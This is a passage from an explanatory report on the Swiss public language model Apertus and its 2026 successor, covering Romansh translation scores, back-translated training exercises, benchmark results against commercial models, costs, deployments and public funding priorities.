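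The Apertus team also shifted its mixture towards the familiar subjects of mathematics and code during training. Based on the sizes of the datasets in each stage, multilingual web text fell from about 41% of the mixture at the start to 33% at the end.

A smaller share of non-English text does not necessarily make a model worse in other languages. In one trial, researchers replaced 30% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training mixture with better English text for the last 100 billion tokens. The average score on multilingual benchmarks rose slightly, from 44.3% to 44.6%. The trial was too short to show how a low share of non-English text throughout training would affect a model.

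### Romansh translation and regional exams

Romansh is one of Switzerland's four official languages, although only some tens of thousands of people speak it. It has five regional varieties and a standard form. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested translation between German and all six, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a human translation. Here are the results for two of the regional varieties:

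| Translation | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to Sursilvan | 12.8 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Sursilvan to German | 31.0 | 37.3 | 28.0 |
| German to Sutsilvan | 7.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Sutsilvan to German | 20.3 | 27.9 | 16.0 |

Even the 8-billion-parameter Apertus scored higher than the much larger Llama, so a small public model can beat a large commercial one in a neglected language. Apertus 8B's lead was less than a point when writing Romansh, which none of the three models did well.

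On exams, how Apertus compares with Llama 3.1 depends on model size. INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages, and the Apertus team extended it to 45 more. Before post-training, the small Apertus scored 1.8 points below Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU in English, but 6 points above it on the original INCLUDE and level with it on the extension. The large Apertus scored below Llama 3.1 70B on all three, by 10.7 points on MMLU, 7.1 on the original INCLUDE and 5.2 on the extension. Broader language coverage could explain why the gap between the large models shrinks, but both scored poorly on the added languages, which leaves less room for a gap there.

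The large model's weakness probably has little to do with languages. It scored only a few points above the smaller model on most of these tests, and below it on questions about Switzerland. The team suspects that it set the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) too low. It was on a tight schedule and had no time to test other values at full scale. A commercial laboratory would have had more practice and more computing power for such tests, and in this case that advantage mattered more than having nearly five times as much non-English text.

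### Apertus 1.5

A successor arrived in July 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe how they continued training the old models on 4 trillion more tokens for the small one and 2 trillion for the large one, adding images and audio. These are scores in percent after post-training, with extended reasoning switched off:

| Model | MMLU (English) | Global-MMLU | INCLUDE, 45 added languages | SwitzerlandQA |
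|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 70.5 | 59.4 | 39.5 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 56.9 | 33.8 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.7 | 74.6 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 76.5 | 66.5 | 41.8 | 69.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.5 | 84.7 | 54.6 | 77.8 |

The small Apertus beats Llama 3.1 8B on all three tests outside English, but Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. Xu and colleagues write that Apertus trails Qwen3.5 by 13 points in English but by only two or three on multilingual and cultural tests. In their own figures, however, the gap averages about six points across all twelve of those tests, and it is 15 points on Global-MMLU.

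Google's Gemma 4 has fewer than half as many parameters as the large Apertus model but scores 8 points higher on SwitzerlandQA, the Apertus team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland. The strongest closed models are even further ahead. Claude Mythos 5 scores 93.2% on Global-MMLU, although it was tested under different conditions.

The continued training also moved Apertus towards the subjects that companies favour. Before post-training, the small model's average on reasoning, mathematics and code rose from 34.0% to 53.1%, while its average on six multilingual tests fell from 50.3% to 49.5%. As with Olmo 3, developers without a sales motive ended up with a fairly similar emphasis to that of companies.

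### A language organisation supplies the data

The clearest success of Apertus 1.5 came from a small, specific dataset. The first version often mixed up the varieties of Romansh, so Xu and colleagues built exercises for each one by back-translation:

1. They took Romansh text from a collection released with the first Apertus and used a classifier to identify its variety.
2. A translation system turned the text into German.
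3. During post-training, the model practised translating the German back into that variety of Romansh.

The answer the model learns to produce is therefore genuine Romansh, and any machine errors are in the German question. The team included 5,000 examples per variety, or 30,000 in all.

Bilingual reviewers scored Apertus 1.5's translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, at 77.1 points out of 100, up from 51.8 for the first version, according to *Lia Rumantscha* (2026), an article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com. Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for Romansh speakers, attributes the improvement to its work with the University of Zurich. The university had developed a translation system called Alas for the organisation, and Apertus benefited from the training material and research behind Alas.

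The organisation has an interest in this explanation, and Apertus 1.5 differs from its predecessor in many other ways. But its translation did not improve in every language pair. On Swiss government texts, the small model scored 82.2 on an automatic measure for German to Italian in both versions, and its score for German to French went from 80.6 to 80.4. Those scores had less room to rise than the Romansh ones and come from a different measure, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, but it does make general progress an unlikely explanation for the 25-point gain in Romansh.

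Romansh text is scarce, and nobody could have added much more of it in a few months. The form of the text changed instead. If a modest set of well-designed exercises can remove so much of a model's weakness in a language, scarcity explains less of that weakness than it seems to. Developers with no customers in the language have little reason to commission such exercises.

### Does open data reach commercial models?

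At least one leading developer uses a charitable dataset. OpenAI names Common Crawl, a web archive that a non-profit gives away, as a source for GPT-6 Astra. FineWeb2 consists of pages from the same archive, so a company that already uses Common Crawl would gain better cleaning from it but no new text. Leading developers describe their training data so vaguely that it is hard to tell whether they use FineWeb2 or the Romansh collections. None of them has published a comparison of a leading model trained with and without such a dataset, which would be needed to measure the benefit. Datasets made for alignment research would face the same uncertainty.

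The documented influence is that of commercial models on public ones. Xu and colleagues used models from Alibaba, OpenAI and other companies to write many of the example answers for Apertus 1.5, including those in its multilingual post-training data. If those companies' models write a language badly, a public model trained on their answers may pick up the same faults.

Open multilingual data can also raise a model's benchmark scores without improving its command of the language. Xu and colleagues used a program to search a public dataset called PangeaInstruct for overlap with benchmarks, and it flagged 9,114 examples. After inspecting 100 of them, they estimated that about 71% of the flagged examples were translated test questions. They removed the contaminated examples, but a developer who didn't check could mistake higher scores from leaked answers for better language ability.

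Smaller organisations use the public model itself. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), the project's community lead counts at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred derived models. AI Singapore chose Apertus because researchers can see exactly what it was trained on, and adapted it to several South-East Asian languages. The Swiss canton of Ticino translates administrative documents with a version of the 8-billion-parameter model. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that a local firm, Artificialy, refined this version with translation data, including Romanian and Ukrainian, and with human feedback. The praise for its quality comes from Artificialy itself. The Zurich agency Liip told Ibrahim that it had not used Apertus for any client because the model wasn't ready.

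### What Apertus cost

*Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), puts the cost of electricity for training at more than a million Swiss francs. The training took several months on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Running 4,096 chips for three months uses 8.8 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $18 million to $27 million at an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour.

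Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in four to six hours. The comparison is uneven, because Anthropic's figure includes serving its customers, and the estimate for Apertus leaves out salaries and preliminary experiments. Even if Apertus actually cost five times the estimate, a leading developer could pay for the whole project with about a day's spending, so it could certainly afford 30,000 Romansh exercises.

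The sum is larger for the public sector than it looks, because Apertus takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources. Its community lead acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about whether it should. An expert at Artificialy estimated that the first version was already about two years behind the best American models at launch. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical lead replies that the project aims to give organisations something trustworthy to build on, not to compete with companies' frontier models. That is a reasonable aim, though it means a Romansh speaker may have to choose between a model that writes Romansh better and one that is better at everything else.

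### Public priorities

Public developers have their own constraints and preferences, some of which reduce performance. The Apertus team removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from older crawls, which eliminated about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. Restricting post-training data to permissive licences hurt performance more. In a trial on the 8-billion-parameter model, it lowered the average over 13 benchmarks from 44.3% to 41.7%. One version of MMLU fell from 51.3% to 25.3%, about the score expected from guessing, so the model may have lost the ability to answer in the required format rather than the knowledge. The team accepted the lower scores for the sake of compliance.

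Governments also tend to fund data for their own constituents, much as companies fund it for their customers. Romansh got its own exercises, test set and human reviewers because it is a Swiss national language. Yoruba has far more speakers but no comparable constituency in Switzerland. The Apertus team did release post-training datasets for African languages, so its interests extend beyond Switzerland. But if each government paid only for its own languages, those whose governments are poor or indifferent would still be neglected. Charities could fill some of these gaps if they chose languages by need.

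A harder objection is that better general models may soon make this spending unnecessary. General progress probably explains most of how far the best model has caught up in Yoruba, and Gemma 4's lead on Swiss questions also supports the objection. But both results come from multiple-choice exams. Writing correct Sursilvan requires vocabulary and grammar that English text doesn't contain, and writing is where the special exercises helped.

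If the objection is right about some tasks, it is a stronger argument against funding models than against funding data. A model loses its value within a year or two, whereas the Romansh text released with the first Apertus also supplied the exercises for the second. The test set may stay useful longest, since any developer can now use it to measure how well its model writes Romansh.
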